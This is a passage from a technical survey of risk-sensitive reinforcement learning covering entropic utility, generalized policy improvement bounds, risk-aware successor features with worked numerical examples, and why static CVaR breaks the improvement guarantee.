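Consider runs with steps numbered 0 to T and no discounting. Let Qₕ(s, a) be the entropic utility of the return from step h onward when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. The entropic Bellman equation is

Qₕ(s, a) = U_β[r + Qₕ₊₁(s′, π(s′))] = (1/β) log E[exp(β(r + Qₕ₊₁(s′, π(s′))))]

where s′ is the next state and r is the reward for the transition. All values after the final step are zero, so the agent can start there and work backwards. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) credits this Bellman equation to Howard and Matheson, who published it in 1972.

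The equation holds because the exponential of a sum is a product. If G′ is the return after the first step, then exp(β(r + G′)) = exp(βr) × exp(βG′). Once the next state is known, the first factor is fixed and the second averages exp(βQₕ₊₁). The agent can therefore replace the distribution of later returns with one number per state.

The safe and hazardous routes provide a check. At β = −0.1 their utilities are 10 and −60.9. Suppose a step costs 1 and leads to the safe route with probability 0.9 and to the hazardous route with probability 0.1. The Bellman equation needs only the two utilities:

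exp(0.1) × (0.9 × exp(−1) + 0.1 × exp(6.09)) ≈ 49.1

The longer method is to list the returns of the complete runs, which are 9 with probability 0.9, 12 with probability 0.098 and −101 with probability 0.002. The average of exp(−0.1R) over these runs is again 49.1, so both methods give a utility of −38.9.

### Time consistency

In that calculation, a guaranteed return of −60.9 could replace the hazardous route without changing the score at the start. This property, called time consistency, means that replacing everything still uncertain at a later time with its value at that time leaves the current score unchanged. It matters for planning because an agent that prefers one continuation to another in every later state also prefers it from the start. Value at risk and CVaR lack this property.

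Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, prove that very few measures have it. Their theorem covers measures that satisfy monotonicity and cash invariance and give a certain return of zero a score of zero. It adds three conditions:

- The measure is time consistent.
- It is law invariant, meaning that the score at the start depends only on the probability distribution of the total return.
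- It is "relevant", meaning that any possible loss, however small or unlikely, gives an otherwise zero return a score below zero.

Only entropic utilities meet all these conditions, with the mean and the worst possible return as limiting cases. Positive values of β, which favour risk, also qualify. Only the mean and the worst case in this family are coherent, so a designer who wants moderate caution has to give up positive homogeneity or one of the theorem's conditions.

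The original theorem assumes infinitely many time steps, with fresh randomness at each. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) proves that two periods are enough to require the entropic form, so the restriction also applies to short runs.

Without cash invariance, Kupper and Schachermayer obtain a much larger family of utilities, which average u(R) for some continuous, strictly increasing function u and then convert the result back into units of return. If u is the square root, for example, an agent that has earned nothing so far prefers a certain 4 to an even chance of 0 or 10, but one that has already earned 90 prefers the gamble. Such an agent has to remember its past earnings to choose well, while an agent with entropic utility does not, because cash invariance removes past earnings from the comparison.

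Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, reach a similar conclusion for agents that plan by working backwards. They show that this method works for a measure only if it meets two conditions. First, mixing two return distributions with the same third distribution must not reverse their ranking, which leaves only expected utilities. Second, adding a constant to both returns must not reverse the ranking, which leaves only exponential utilities and the mean. The result applies to continuous measures and undiscounted runs of fixed length. It holds even if the agent stores the full return distribution in every state, because the agent must still choose each action before it knows the rewards from earlier in the run. Adding the accumulated reward to the state avoids the restriction but requires much more computation.

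These results concern exact optimisation of one score for the whole return, so they do not rule out GPI with other measures. A designer can, for instance, reapply CVaR at every step, which restores time consistency but loses law invariance.

### The improvement guarantee

Suppose the agent has estimated the entropic utility of every source policy on the target task, and every estimate is within ε of the true value. At each step it takes the action with the highest estimate. Theorem 1 of Gimelfarb and colleagues states that, for every state and action at step h,

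Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2(T − h + 1)ε

where Q^π is the utility of the GPI policy and Qᵢ that of source policy i. The source policies can be arbitrary deterministic policies. They need not be optimal for any task, and the agent may have learned them with a different β or with no risk aversion at all.

The proof is by backward induction from the end of the run, where all values are zero and so the inequality holds. Assume the inequality holds at step h + 1 with a total allowance of c = 2(T − h)ε. Let M be the largest true utility among the source policies and M̃ the largest estimate, which differs from M by at most ε. In the table, values at s′ refer to step h + 1.

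| Line of the proof | Reason |
|---|---|
| Q^π(s, a) = U[r + Q^π(s′, π(s′))] | Bellman equation for the GPI policy |
| ≥ U[r + M(s′, π(s′)) − c] | Assumption about step h + 1; **monotonicity** |
| ≥ U[r + M̃(s′, π(s′)) − c − ε] | M̃ exceeds M by at most ε; **monotonicity** |
| = U[r + max over b of M̃(s′, b) − c − ε] | GPI takes the action with the highest estimate |
| ≥ U[r + max over b of M(s′, b) − c − 2ε] | M exceeds M̃ by at most ε; **monotonicity** |
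| = U[r + max over b of M(s′, b)] − c − 2ε | **Cash invariance** |
| ≥ U[r + Qᵢ(s′, πᵢ(s′))] − c − 2ε | The maximum is at least the value of following source i; **monotonicity** |
| = Qᵢ(s, a) − c − 2ε | Bellman equation for source i |

The new allowance, c + 2ε, equals 2(T − h + 1)ε, which completes the step. Since i was arbitrary, the inequality holds for the best source policy. The proof uses only monotonicity, cash invariance and the Bellman equation, not concavity, so the theorem also holds for a risk-seeking agent with positive β.

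In the two-junction example, each source policy takes the hazardous route once, and GPI with mean returns takes it twice. At β = −0.1, each source policy has a utility of −60.9 + 10 = −50.9. GPI with entropic utilities takes the safe route at the first junction, because following source A from there is also safe at the second junction and gives a total of 20. It takes the safe route again at the second junction, so its return is 20 on every run.

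The error allowance can be large. Each decision can contribute as much as 2ε, because the agent may overrate the action it takes by ε and underrate the best alternative by the same amount. In the grid example, Gimelfarb and colleagues simulated runs with T = 35. If ε were 0.1, the allowance at the start would be 2 × 36 × 0.1 = 7.2, more than a third of the 20 points for reaching the goal. The allowance does not depend directly on β, but a strongly risk-averse utility may be harder to estimate, which would increase ε.

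### Distance from the best possible policy

Theorem 2 limits how far the GPI policy can fall short of the target task's optimal policy, with utility Q*. It assumes that each source policy is optimal for its own task at the same β. For each source task, find the largest difference between its reward and the target's over all transitions, and let δ be the smallest of these distances. Then, at step h,

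Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ 2(T − h + 1)(δ + ε)

Monotonicity and cash invariance also imply that if two returns never differ by more than some amount, their utilities differ by at most that amount. The proof uses this fact, which Gimelfarb and colleagues derive from a dual formula printed with a supremum. (For negative β it should be an infimum, but the argument still works.) Changing the reward by at most δ per step can therefore change both the utility of any fixed policy and the best achievable utility by at most (T − h + 1)δ. Together, these two bounds put the nearest source policy within 2(T − h + 1)δ of optimal on the target task, and Theorem 1 gives the term for ε.

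δ is a maximum over transitions, so a rare event affects it as much as a common one. If two tasks differ only in a penalty of 20 that applies 2% of the times an action is taken, the average reward for that action differs by 0.4, but δ is 20. A risk-averse agent may give the rare event far more than 2% of the weight, so a bound that holds for every β has to allow for the full difference of 20.

This makes the bound uninformative for the grid example. Each source task differs from the target by 20 in its penalty for one type of trap, so with T = 35 the bound is 2 × 36 × 20 = 1,440, while no two returns in the grid can differ by more than about 75. The GPI policy was still optimal. Theorem 2 is useful mainly when the new rewards are close to old ones at every transition.

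### Discounting changes the degree of caution

With a discount factor γ, the return after the first step counts as γG′. The scaling identity for entropic utility then gives

U_β[γG′] = γ × U_{γβ}[G′]

The agent must therefore evaluate the next state with risk aversion γβ, the one after that with γ²β, and so on. *RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) derives the corresponding Bellman equations and points out that the agent becomes less risk-averse as a run goes on.

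Suppose β = −0.1 and γ = 0.95, and the agent reaches the junction between the safe and hazardous routes t steps into a run. The hazardous route has the higher utility only when the discounted risk parameter, βγ^t, is closer to zero than about −0.0049. The agent therefore takes the safe route through step 58 and the hazardous route from step 59, although the disaster would be just as severe.

*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) gives an example in which a decision maker repeatedly chooses between gambles with average rewards of 2 and 1.4. The optimal plan is to take the gamble with the lower average first and the other every time after that. A decision maker who solved the problem again at the second choice, with the original β, would depart from this plan. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026) prove in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive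 stochastic control* that, with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy always stops changing after a finite number of steps. If β is close enough to zero, an unchanging policy is optimal from the start.

To handle the change in caution, Gimelfarb and colleagues add the accumulated discount z to the state. It starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by γ. The agent keeps β fixed and scales the rewards instead:

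J(s, a, z) = U_β[zr + J(s′, π(s′, γz), γz)]

The utility of the whole discounted return is J(s, a, 1). With this larger state, the earlier proof works almost unchanged. If every estimate is accurate to within εz, the GPI policy is worse than the best source policy by at most 2εz/(1 − γ). At the start of a run, where z = 1, this bound is 40ε for γ = 0.95, the same as for expected return. The bound on the distance from the optimal policy becomes 2(δ + ε)z/(1 − γ).

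Carrying z gives the agent much more to learn, because it needs values for z = 1, γ, γ² and so on. Gimelfarb and colleagues leave z out of their practical algorithms. Theorem 1 still holds when the source policies ignore z, because it allows any source policies. But Theorem 2 compares GPI with the best policy that uses z, so its error term has to include the gap between that policy and the best one that ignores z. Better value estimates cannot remove this gap.

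The guarantee weakens further if the GPI policy does not account for z, because the proof requires the agent to take the action with the highest utility at the current z. An agent that applies the full β throughout uses the wrong degree of caution later in the run, so ε must also cover the difference between the utilities at β and at zβ. For the hazardous route at β = −0.1, that difference approaches 71.6 as z goes to zero, which makes a guarantee with an allowance of 40ε useless.

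A designer who prefers an agent whose caution does not fade can apply entropic utility again at every step with the same β. This recursive objective is no longer the entropic utility of the total discounted return, but according to *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025), it always has an optimal policy that does not change over time. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) argues more generally that discounted expected utility is limited in representing decision makers who avoid or seek risk, and that applying a risk measure at every step can overcome these limitations.

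Another option is to drop the discount. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, show that an unchanging policy can maximise the entropic utility of the undiscounted total in "transient" problems, where runs eventually end. They suggest that this objective may suit many risk-averse applications better. For the discounted objective, *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) develops algorithms that look for the best unchanging policy, and reports that no earlier tabular learning algorithm finds it.

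### What the guarantee implies for disasters

Entropic utility limits the probability of very low returns. When β is negative, the return R is at or below a threshold x exactly when exp(βR) is at or above exp(βx). Markov's inequality states that a positive random quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. Here the mean is E[exp(βR)] = exp(βU), where U is the entropic utility, so

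P(R ≤ x) ≤ exp(βU) / exp(βx) = exp(|β|(x − U))

With β = −0.1, a policy with utility U = 5 has a probability of at most exp(−5.5), or about 0.4%, of a return of −50 or less. If the best source policy has this utility and the evaluations are exact, Theorem 1 extends the bound to the stitched policy. With the allowance of 7.2 from the grid calculation, the stitched policy's utility could be as low as −2.2, which raises the bound to about 0.8%.

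A mean return of 5 gives no comparable limit by itself, because a large enough gain can offset any disaster in the mean. Entropic utility gives large gains little weight. For the hazardous route at β = −0.1, the formula limits the probability of a return of −100 to 2.0%, almost exactly the true figure. For thresholds above −60.9, however, the limit is greater than 1 and therefore uninformative.

The designer can also start from a probability and solve for the threshold. In the example with U = 5, at most 1% of runs return 5 − 10 × ln 100 ≈ −41 or less. Each β gives a different threshold, and the highest is called entropic value at risk. Hau and colleagues describe it as the tightest cautious estimate of value at risk and CVaR that this type of inequality can give. Entropic value at risk is coherent but not time consistent, so they optimise it by solving a series of entropic problems with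 different values of β.

In discounted problems, the limit applies to the discounted return. At γ = 0.95, a loss of 100 at step 60 lowers that return by only 4.6, so a policy can have high utility even if many long runs end in catastrophe.

The choice of β matters just as much. At β = −0.004, the hazardous route has a utility of 10.16, against 10 for the safe route, so an agent whose only source policy takes the safe route would switch to the hazardous one. Theorem 1 still holds because utility has increased, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 2%. The formula's upper bound on the probability of a return of −100 or less is as high as 64%.

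Even with a suitable β, Theorem 1 guarantees only as much utility as the best source policy has. If every policy in the library is dangerous, the stitched policy may be dangerous too. With GPI, the agent can sometimes avoid a hazard that all the source policies accept, because it considers actions they would not take. But it evaluates each action as if it will follow a source policy afterwards. Suppose the only source policy takes the hazardous route, and avoiding the hazard requires two turns in a row. After the first turn, the source policy would go back to the hazardous route, adding two steps. At β = −0.1, the agent therefore values the first turn at −62.9 and going straight ahead at −60.9. It never starts the detour, and 2% of its runs end in disaster.

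## Predicting a stored policy's risk on a new task

The improvement guarantee assumes that the agent can estimate every source policy's entropic utility on the target task. Running each policy on that task would use up the time that transfer should save, and the trial runs could end in disaster. For average returns, successor features remove the need for trial runs. Gimelfarb and colleagues extend this to risk with risk-aware successor features (RaSF), which also store how much the features vary from run to run.

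### What average features leave out

Suppose the agent in the two-route example is a delivery robot. The first feature is the fraction of its cargo that it delivers, and the second is the damage to the robot, from 0 (none) to 1 (destroyed). The weights are w = (13, −100). On the hazardous route, the robot delivers all its cargo and takes no damage in 98% of runs. In the other 2%, it delivers nothing and is destroyed. The successor features are therefore ψ = (0.98, 0.02), and the average return is 12.74 − 2 = 10.74.

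A second policy spills 2% of the cargo and damages 2% of the robot on every run. Its successor features are also (0.98, 0.02), but it returns 10.74 every time. The first policy destroys a robot every fifty runs on average, yet no calculation from ψ and w alone can distinguish it from the second.

The random vector Ψ holds the feature totals of a single run. Its mean is ψ, and the return is Ψᵀw. Unlike the mean, entropic utility is not linear, so the agent can't calculate it from ψ alone and needs the distribution of Ψᵀw, which changes with w.

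### The mean-variance score

A Taylor expansion reduces that distribution to two numbers. When β is close to zero, exp(βR) is approximately 1 + βR + β²R²/2. Averaging this and using log(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2 gives

log E[exp(βR)] ≈ βE[R] + (β²/2)(E[R²] − E[R]²)

The last bracket is the variance of R. Dividing by β produces

U_β[R] ≈ E[R] + (β/2)Var[R]

For a return of the form Ψᵀw, the variance is wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature totals. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries measure how pairs of features vary together. The RaSF score of a source policy is therefore

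ψᵀw + (β/2)wᵀΣw

GPI then takes the action with the highest score. Neither ψ nor Σ depends on w or β, so the designer can change the task or the degree of caution and get new scores immediately. But the agent must store ψ and Σ for each state and action. With 13 features, the number in the robot-arm experiment, that means 13 averages and 91 distinct entries of Σ per state and action.

On the hazardous route, each feature has a variance of 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. Their covariance is −0.0196, because the robot delivers its cargo exactly when it avoids the wreck. This gives

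wᵀΣw = 0.0196 × 13² + 0.0196 × 100² + 2 × 0.0196 × 13 × 100 = 250.27

which is the variance calculated directly from the returns. The first two terms come from the diagonal of Σ and add up to 199.31. The remaining 50.96 comes from the covariance, since a wreck costs the robot its delivery payment as well.

### How the approximation can reverse a choice

At β = −0.005, the hazardous route scores 10.74 − 0.0025 × 250.27 = 10.11 and the safe route scores 10, so an agent using RaSF takes the hazardous route. The hazardous route's exact entropic utility is 9.985, so an agent that used the exact value would take the safe route. Both agents have the same β and perfect knowledge of the hazardous route. They disagree only because the Taylor expansion omits some terms.

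The first omitted term depends on the asymmetry of the returns. Including it lowers the score to 10.001, still just above the safe route's score. Adding the next term lowers it to 9.987 and reverses the choice. Gimelfarb and colleagues note that such terms are much harder to calculate as functions of w. They know of no closed formulas from the fourth order onward, so adding terms would lose the instant evaluation that makes the method useful.

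The mirror-image route has the same mean and variance as the hazardous one, so it also scores 10.11, although its exact utility is 10.21.

Greater caution makes the error larger. At β = −0.1, the RaSF score of the hazardous route is −1.8 and its entropic utility is −60.9. An agent using either measure would choose a certain return of 10 over the route. But if the only alternative were a detour with a certain return of −5, an agent using RaSF would still risk the disaster, while one using exact entropic utility would prefer the detour by a wide margin. The gap of about 59 between the two scores is part of the evaluation error ε in the improvement theorem, and with an ε that large the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

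The score is exact when returns follow a normal distribution, which is symmetrical and has thin tails. For returns with several separate outcomes, Gimelfarb and colleagues suggest using a mixture of distributions. One component could describe ordinary runs and another the disasters, which would give the exact utility in the two-route example. However, the agent would have to learn every component and its probability, and Gimelfarb and colleagues did not test this approach in their experiments.

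### Learning the covariance

Σ satisfies a Bellman equation of its own. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, reaches s′ and takes the policy's action a′ there. With no discounting, the transition adds its features φ to the totals, so

Ψ(s, a) − ψ(s, a) = δ + [Ψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s′, a′)]

where δ = φ + ψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a). The left side is the difference between the run's actual and expected totals. Part of that difference, δ, is known once the agent reaches s′, and the bracket contains the part that depends on the rest of the run.

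Multiplying each side by its own transpose and averaging turns the left side into Σ(s, a). On the right, the cross terms average zero, because the bracket has a mean of zero from every next state. This leaves

Σ(s, a) = E[δδᵀ + Σ(s′, a′)]

With a discount factor γ, δ contains γψ(s′, a′), and the covariance at the next state is multiplied by γ². If the hazardous route is a single step, the damage component of δ is −0.02 in 98% of runs and 0.98 in the other 2%. Its average square is 0.0196, which equals the variance of the damage.

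An agent can learn both quantities as it acts. After each transition, it moves its estimate of ψ towards φ + ψ(s′, a′) and its estimate of Σ towards δδᵀ + Σ(s′, a′). Gimelfarb and colleagues prove that if the squared error in ψ and a related average of products of errors are both at most ε, the recursion gives a covariance within 3ε of the true one.

Lookup tables can meet this condition, but neural networks often can't. Any error in ψ enters δ, and the recursion squares it and adds it to Σ as if it were risk. Suppose a transition is certain and harmless, but the damage component of δ is wrong by 0.1. With a weight of −100, the transition appears to contribute a variance of 0.1² × 100² = 100. Using the same transition to update both ψ and Σ also biases Σ, a problem called double sampling. When Gimelfarb and colleagues trained a network on the robot arm with this recursion, it did not learn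 the variance correctly. They suspect that errors and overestimates in ψ spread into the variance estimate.

### Histograms of feature totals

For the arm, Gimelfarb and colleagues switched to C51, an algorithm by Bellemare, Dabney and Munos that learns a histogram of the return instead of its average. They applied C51 to each feature separately. For every state and action, a neural network gives the probabilities of 51 equally spaced totals that the feature might reach. After a transition, the agent takes the histogram for the next state, multiplies its 51 totals by γ and adds the feature value just observed. The new totals usually fall between the original 51, so the agent divides each probability between the two nearest original totals and trains the network to predict the resulting histogram. The agent calculates the mean and variance of the feature's total from the network's histogram.

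Splitting the probabilities preserves the mean but adds a little variance each time. In the arm experiment, γ is 0.9 and the totals for most features run from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4. By a rough calculation, the added variance can build up to (0.4²/4)/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.21 per feature. The agent would treat this variance as risk even if the feature never varied.

The larger compromise is treating the features as independent. Gimelfarb and colleagues learn a separate histogram for each of the 13 features, because a joint histogram would need 51¹³ cells, or about 10²². The off-diagonal entries of Σ are then zero. For the hazardous route, the estimate no longer accounts for the fact that a wreck also loses the delivery payment, and the estimated variance falls from 250.27 to 199.31.

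Independence would also allow entropic utility to be calculated without the Taylor expansion, by adding the utilities of the separate features. Gimelfarb and colleagues rejected this because the exponentials overflow near the ends of the histograms, especially when β or the rewards are large. The table compares the options for the hazardous route, using exact probabilities in every row.

| Calculation | Score at β = −0.005 | The safe route wins when β is below about |
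|---|---|---|
| Exact entropic utility | 9.985 | −0.0049 |
| Mean-variance, full covariance | 10.11 | −0.0059 |
| Entropic utility, features independent | 10.15 | −0.0061 |
| Mean-variance, diagonal only | 10.24 | −0.0074 |

Each shortcut makes the hazardous route look better, and the version that Gimelfarb and colleagues used on the arm combines both. A designer would need a β about 50% further from zero to get the same choice as exact utility gives at β = −0.0049. Assuming independence can also make an agent overestimate risk. For example, if an insurance payment followed every wreck, it would partly cancel the loss, but the agent would treat the two as unrelated.

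### Storing whole distributions

Researchers had worked on joint distributions before RaSF, mostly for other purposes. *Distributional Multivariate Policy Evaluation and Exploration with the Bellman GAN* (2018) proposes learning the distribution of a vector of returns with a generative adversarial network. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) learns the joint distribution of returns from several sources of reward, including their correlations, to give the agent a better internal representation of its environment. If the sources are features, this joint distribution captures the correlations that RaSF's separate histograms don't, and an agent could combine it with a new w to obtain the full return distribution. *Foundations of Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this as a possible use, along with risk-sensitive policy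 improvement.

Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024), in *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation*, do without features and store distributions over states. Each run has an occupancy, the discounted share of time that it spends in each state. The successor representation keeps only the average occupancy of all runs, while the "distributional successor measure" of Wiltzer and colleagues keeps the probability of each possible occupancy. For a reward r that depends only on the state, the return of a run is

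G = (average of r over the run's occupancy) / (1 − γ)

Given a new reward function, the agent can therefore convert the stored distribution of occupancies into a distribution of returns without further learning. Wiltzer and colleagues illustrate this with a T-shaped maze, where a policy goes to the fork and then turns back with probability 1/6, right with probability 1/2 and left with probability 1/3. Suppose these three futures have returns of 0, 10 and −12 in an invented new task. The average occupancy gives a mean return of 1. The agent can also use the three separate occupancies to find that one run in three returns −12, and to calculate CVaR, entropic utility or any other measure of the return distribution.

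The reward has to be a fixed function of the state. If a state only sometimes carries a penalty, the state sequence no longer determines the return. The designer can often avoid this by adding the random event to the state. In Gimelfarb and colleagues' navigation experiment, for example, a trap that fires sends the agent to a separate failure state with a fixed penalty.

A distribution over distributions is too large to store exactly, so Wiltzer and colleagues approximate it with a "δ-model", a set of generative models that each produce sample states from one typical future. Training compares the whole set with the set that a Bellman equation predicts from the next state, which pushes the models to cover different futures. All the models carry equal weight, so with ten models, each represents 10% of runs. On the hazardous route, one model would at best combine the 2% of runs that end in disaster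 with 8% that are ordinary, for a return of −9.6 instead of −100. An agent would need at least fifty models for one of them to represent only the disasters.

Wiltzer and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum and on a grid where wind blows the agent into the corners. For rewards not used in training, the method predicted return distributions much closer to the true ones than the alternatives did. One alternative learned the dynamics and simulated runs step by step, but its errors accumulated. Another, a set of independently trained models, did about as well as guessing that every run returns the true mean, because the models all predicted nearly the same future.

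In the windy grid, they also used the model to rank two policies under two new rewards. Under one reward, the first policy had the higher mean and the second had the higher CVaR, and the model ranked them correctly on both measures. A method that predicts only mean returns would have got the CVaR ranking wrong. However, the CVaR level was 0.4, so the test covered the worst 40% of runs, not rare catastrophes. It also compared complete policies rather than combining them by GPI.

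In *Value Flows*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that histograms miss the detailed structure of the return distribution. They replace the bins with flow matching, a generative technique that gradually transforms random noise into samples from the desired distribution. They also use the model to estimate the variance of the return, and concentrate training on the most uncertain transitions. Across 62 benchmark tasks, the average success rate was 1.3 times that of earlier methods. The model learns returns for a single reward function, so it does not predict risk on a new task. Applying it to each feature separately would give finer distributions than the histograms in RaSF, but would still leave out the covariances between features.

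### The four-room experiment

Gimelfarb and colleagues adapted the four-room navigation test from the original work on successor features. The grid has 13 × 13 cells and contains 18 objects. As before, each of the three object classes gets a new random value between −1 and 1 every 20,000 steps, for 128 tasks in all. Reaching the goal earns 1 point. Some cells contain traps, and each step in one of these cells has a 0.05 probability of triggering the trap, which deducts 2 points and ends the run. The traps lie near objects in two of the rooms, so a cautious agent has to give up some rewards.

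The agent learned ψ and Σ with the covariance recursion and lookup tables, which avoid the errors of neural networks. Gimelfarb and colleagues compared this agent with risk-neutral successor features and with probabilistic policy reuse, which repeatedly picks an old policy according to its past results and mixes its actions with those of a new policy. They also built a risk-aware form of policy reuse that penalises actions with unpredictable outcomes, using a parameter ω that plays the role of β. They ran every method 30 times.

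At β = −2, RaSF earned less reward than risk-neutral successor features and failed less often. Its failures became less frequent from task to task, while the risk-neutral agent's became slightly more frequent. When Gimelfarb and colleagues changed β from 0 to −4, RaSF's total reward fell by about 25%. The same change in ω reduced the total reward of risk-aware policy reuse by about 75%.

Equal values of β and ω do not represent equal caution, since β multiplies a variance and ω multiplies an average prediction error. Policy reuse may therefore have been more cautious than RaSF, but that can't explain the difference between 25% and 75%, because RaSF generally also had fewer failures at the same setting. The more likely reason, which Gimelfarb and colleagues give, is that successor features, unlike policy reuse, exploit the structure of the tasks.

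Without further training, the agents were also tested on 27 new tasks, one for each way of assigning −1, 0 or 1 to the three classes. RaSF almost always stayed away from the dangerous objects. The risk-neutral agent often visited the same parts of the grid on a given task but did not reliably avoid the danger.

The reported values of β may not match the scale in the paper's formula. In the pseudocode, the variance term has the opposite sign from the formula and lacks the factor of ½. The rule for testing the arm also omits the ½. If the experiments followed these rules with the sign corrected, a run labelled β = −2 penalised variance as much as the formula does at β = −4.

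The agents were less cautious than exact entropic utility would have made them, whichever rule they used. Consider a single step in a trap cell, ignoring any reward the agent could have earned later. The expected loss is 0.1 and the variance is 0.19. At β = −2, the formula lowers the score by 0.29, the version without the ½ lowers it by 0.48, and exact entropic utility lowers it by 0.65. Gimelfarb and colleagues call the mean-variance score an excellent approximation and cite their experiments, but those experiments measure rewards and failures, and an agent can do well on both even when its score is far from the true utility.

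### The robot-arm experiment

The second experiment uses a simulated arm with two joints, which must move its tip to a target and keep it there. As in the original arm test, the agent trained on 4 of 12 targets, for 200,000 steps each, and Gimelfarb and colleagues tested it on the other 8. Small random disturbances affect every action. Circular danger zones with a radius of 0.06 surround two of the training targets and four of the test targets. On each step inside a zone, the arm fails with probability 0.035. A failure takes 3 points from the agent but doesn't end the run. The zones are the same in every task, so the agent can learn about those around the test targets when the arm passes through them in training.

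The reward per step is 1 minus four times the distance to the target, so moving from the edge of a zone to the target at its centre gains 4 × 0.06 = 0.24 per step. Failures reduce the expected reward by 0.035 × 3 = 0.105. This is less than the gain, so an agent that maximises average return should enter the zone.

The variance term can make the edge the better choice. A rough illustration is an arm that stays at the centre indefinitely and another that stays at the edge. With γ = 0.9, the centre's expected return is higher by 0.135/(1 − 0.9) = 1.35, but failures there add a variance of about 0.304/(1 − 0.9²) = 1.6. By the RaSF formula, the edge is better when β is below about −1.7, or −0.84 if the test omitted the factor of ½. Gimelfarb and colleagues tried values from 0 to −4, a range that includes both thresholds.

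The arm behaved largely as this calculation predicts. With β = −3, it usually hovered at the boundary of a danger zone, as close to the target as it could get without entering. The risk-neutral version with the same histograms went straight to the centre. Across the test targets, RaSF failed far less often than the risk-neutral version, and its failures kept decreasing as β became more negative, until β reached about −4. On all four training targets, RaSF almost immediately reached more than 75% of the performance of a fully trained C51 agent. The results are averages over 10 runs.

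The comparison with a risk-aware baseline that did not combine stored policies is less clear. The baseline was a single C51 network that received the target's position as an input. RaSF earned more than the baseline at every β that Gimelfarb and colleagues tried, but at most values it failed modestly more often. At β = −4 the two failed equally often, and RaSF still earned much more.

Gimelfarb and colleagues attribute the baseline's low failure count to poor generalisation. The baseline did not reliably find some of the test targets, and an arm that never reaches a target is less likely to enter the zone around it. Their plots of the arm's movements support this. A failure count is a poor measure by itself because an arm that stayed in a safe corner would score perfectly. When they divided return by the number of failures, RaSF did clearly better than the baseline at β = −3 and −4. RaSF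 took 28 to 36 hours per run to train, compared with 6 to 8 for the baseline, because it had four networks instead of one.

Avoiding the danger zones did not always make returns more predictable. Gimelfarb and colleagues divided each agent's mean return on a task by the standard deviation of its returns. RaSF generally had the highest ratio when β was between −1 and −3, but on some tasks it was no better than the risk-neutral version. In its worst runs, the arm settled in the wrong place, switched unstably between movements or went completely astray. The stored variance is supposed to measure randomness in the environment, and it does not show whether the network has learned a bad policy or makes poor predictions for a new task.

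They also repeated the experiment at β = −2 on the assumption that returns follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. The score becomes

ψᵀw − (1/β) log(1 − β²wᵀΣw/2)

Failures fell by almost half, and the average return hardly changed. The formula uses the same ψ and Σ as before, so the improvement came from a steeper penalty on variance, not from any new information about the tail. The penalty becomes infinite when β²wᵀΣw reaches 2. At β = −0.1, this quantity already exceeds 2 for both the hazardous route in the two-route example and the mirror-image route with its rare windfall.

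In the first version of their paper, Gimelfarb and colleagues listed the independence assumption as a limitation. They also expected CVaR to be difficult to include because it depends on percentiles and lacks the expansion on which their score is based. In the final version, they add that entropic utility does not capture tail risk. That criticism applies more to the mean-variance score than to exact entropic utility.

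## Why CVaR breaks the improvement guarantee, and how to restore it

Gimelfarb and colleagues expected CVaR to be hard to combine with fast policy evaluation, because it depends on percentiles. But even if the agent could quickly compute every source policy's exact CVaR, GPI could still produce a policy with a lower CVaR than the best source policy. This happens with static CVaR, which is applied once, to the return of the whole run. The improvement guarantee holds again if the agent applies CVaR at every step, or if it keeps track of how far the run still is from a fixed target.

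### Exact values and a worse policy

This invented example uses a CVaR level of 50%, so CVaR is the average of the worse half of returns. Half of all runs reach state y and return 8. The other half reach state x, where policy A returns 5 and policy B returns 4 or 20 with equal probability. The agent earns nothing before it reaches x or y.

| Source policy | Returns of whole runs | CVaR from the start | CVaR from x |
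|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 (half of runs), 8 (half) | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 (a quarter), 8 (half), 20 (a quarter) | 6 | 4 |

Measured from the start, B is the better policy. The worse half of its runs is made up of a quarter that return 4 and a quarter that return 8, so it averages 6. But an agent using GPI chooses at x, where A scores 5 and B scores 4, so it follows A. Its CVaR from the start is therefore 5, although one of its source policies achieves 6.

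The comparison goes wrong because the tail of the remaining return is not the tail of the whole return. Under A, every run through x returns 5, and these runs make up the entire worse half of all runs. Under B, half of the runs through x return 20, so runs through y that return 8 replace them in the worse half. The CVaR at x does not reflect this improvement because it covers only the runs through x that return 4.

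CVaR is monotone and cash invariant, as the proof for entropic utility required, but static CVaR has no comparable Bellman equation. Replacing B's gamble at x with a guaranteed return of 4 would leave the CVaR at x unchanged at 4 but lower the CVaR from the start from 6 to 4. The CVaR at x is therefore not enough to calculate the CVaR from the start.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call the missing property "indifference to mixtures". A measure has this property if, whenever one set of return distributions scores at least as high as another in every state, the first set also scores at least as high when chance decides which state the agent reaches. In the example, A scores at least as high as B at both x and y, but lower on the mixture of the two. They prove that for any measure without this property,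 there is a task where an agent can choose the best-scoring action at every step, using optimal return distributions, and still have a suboptimal policy.

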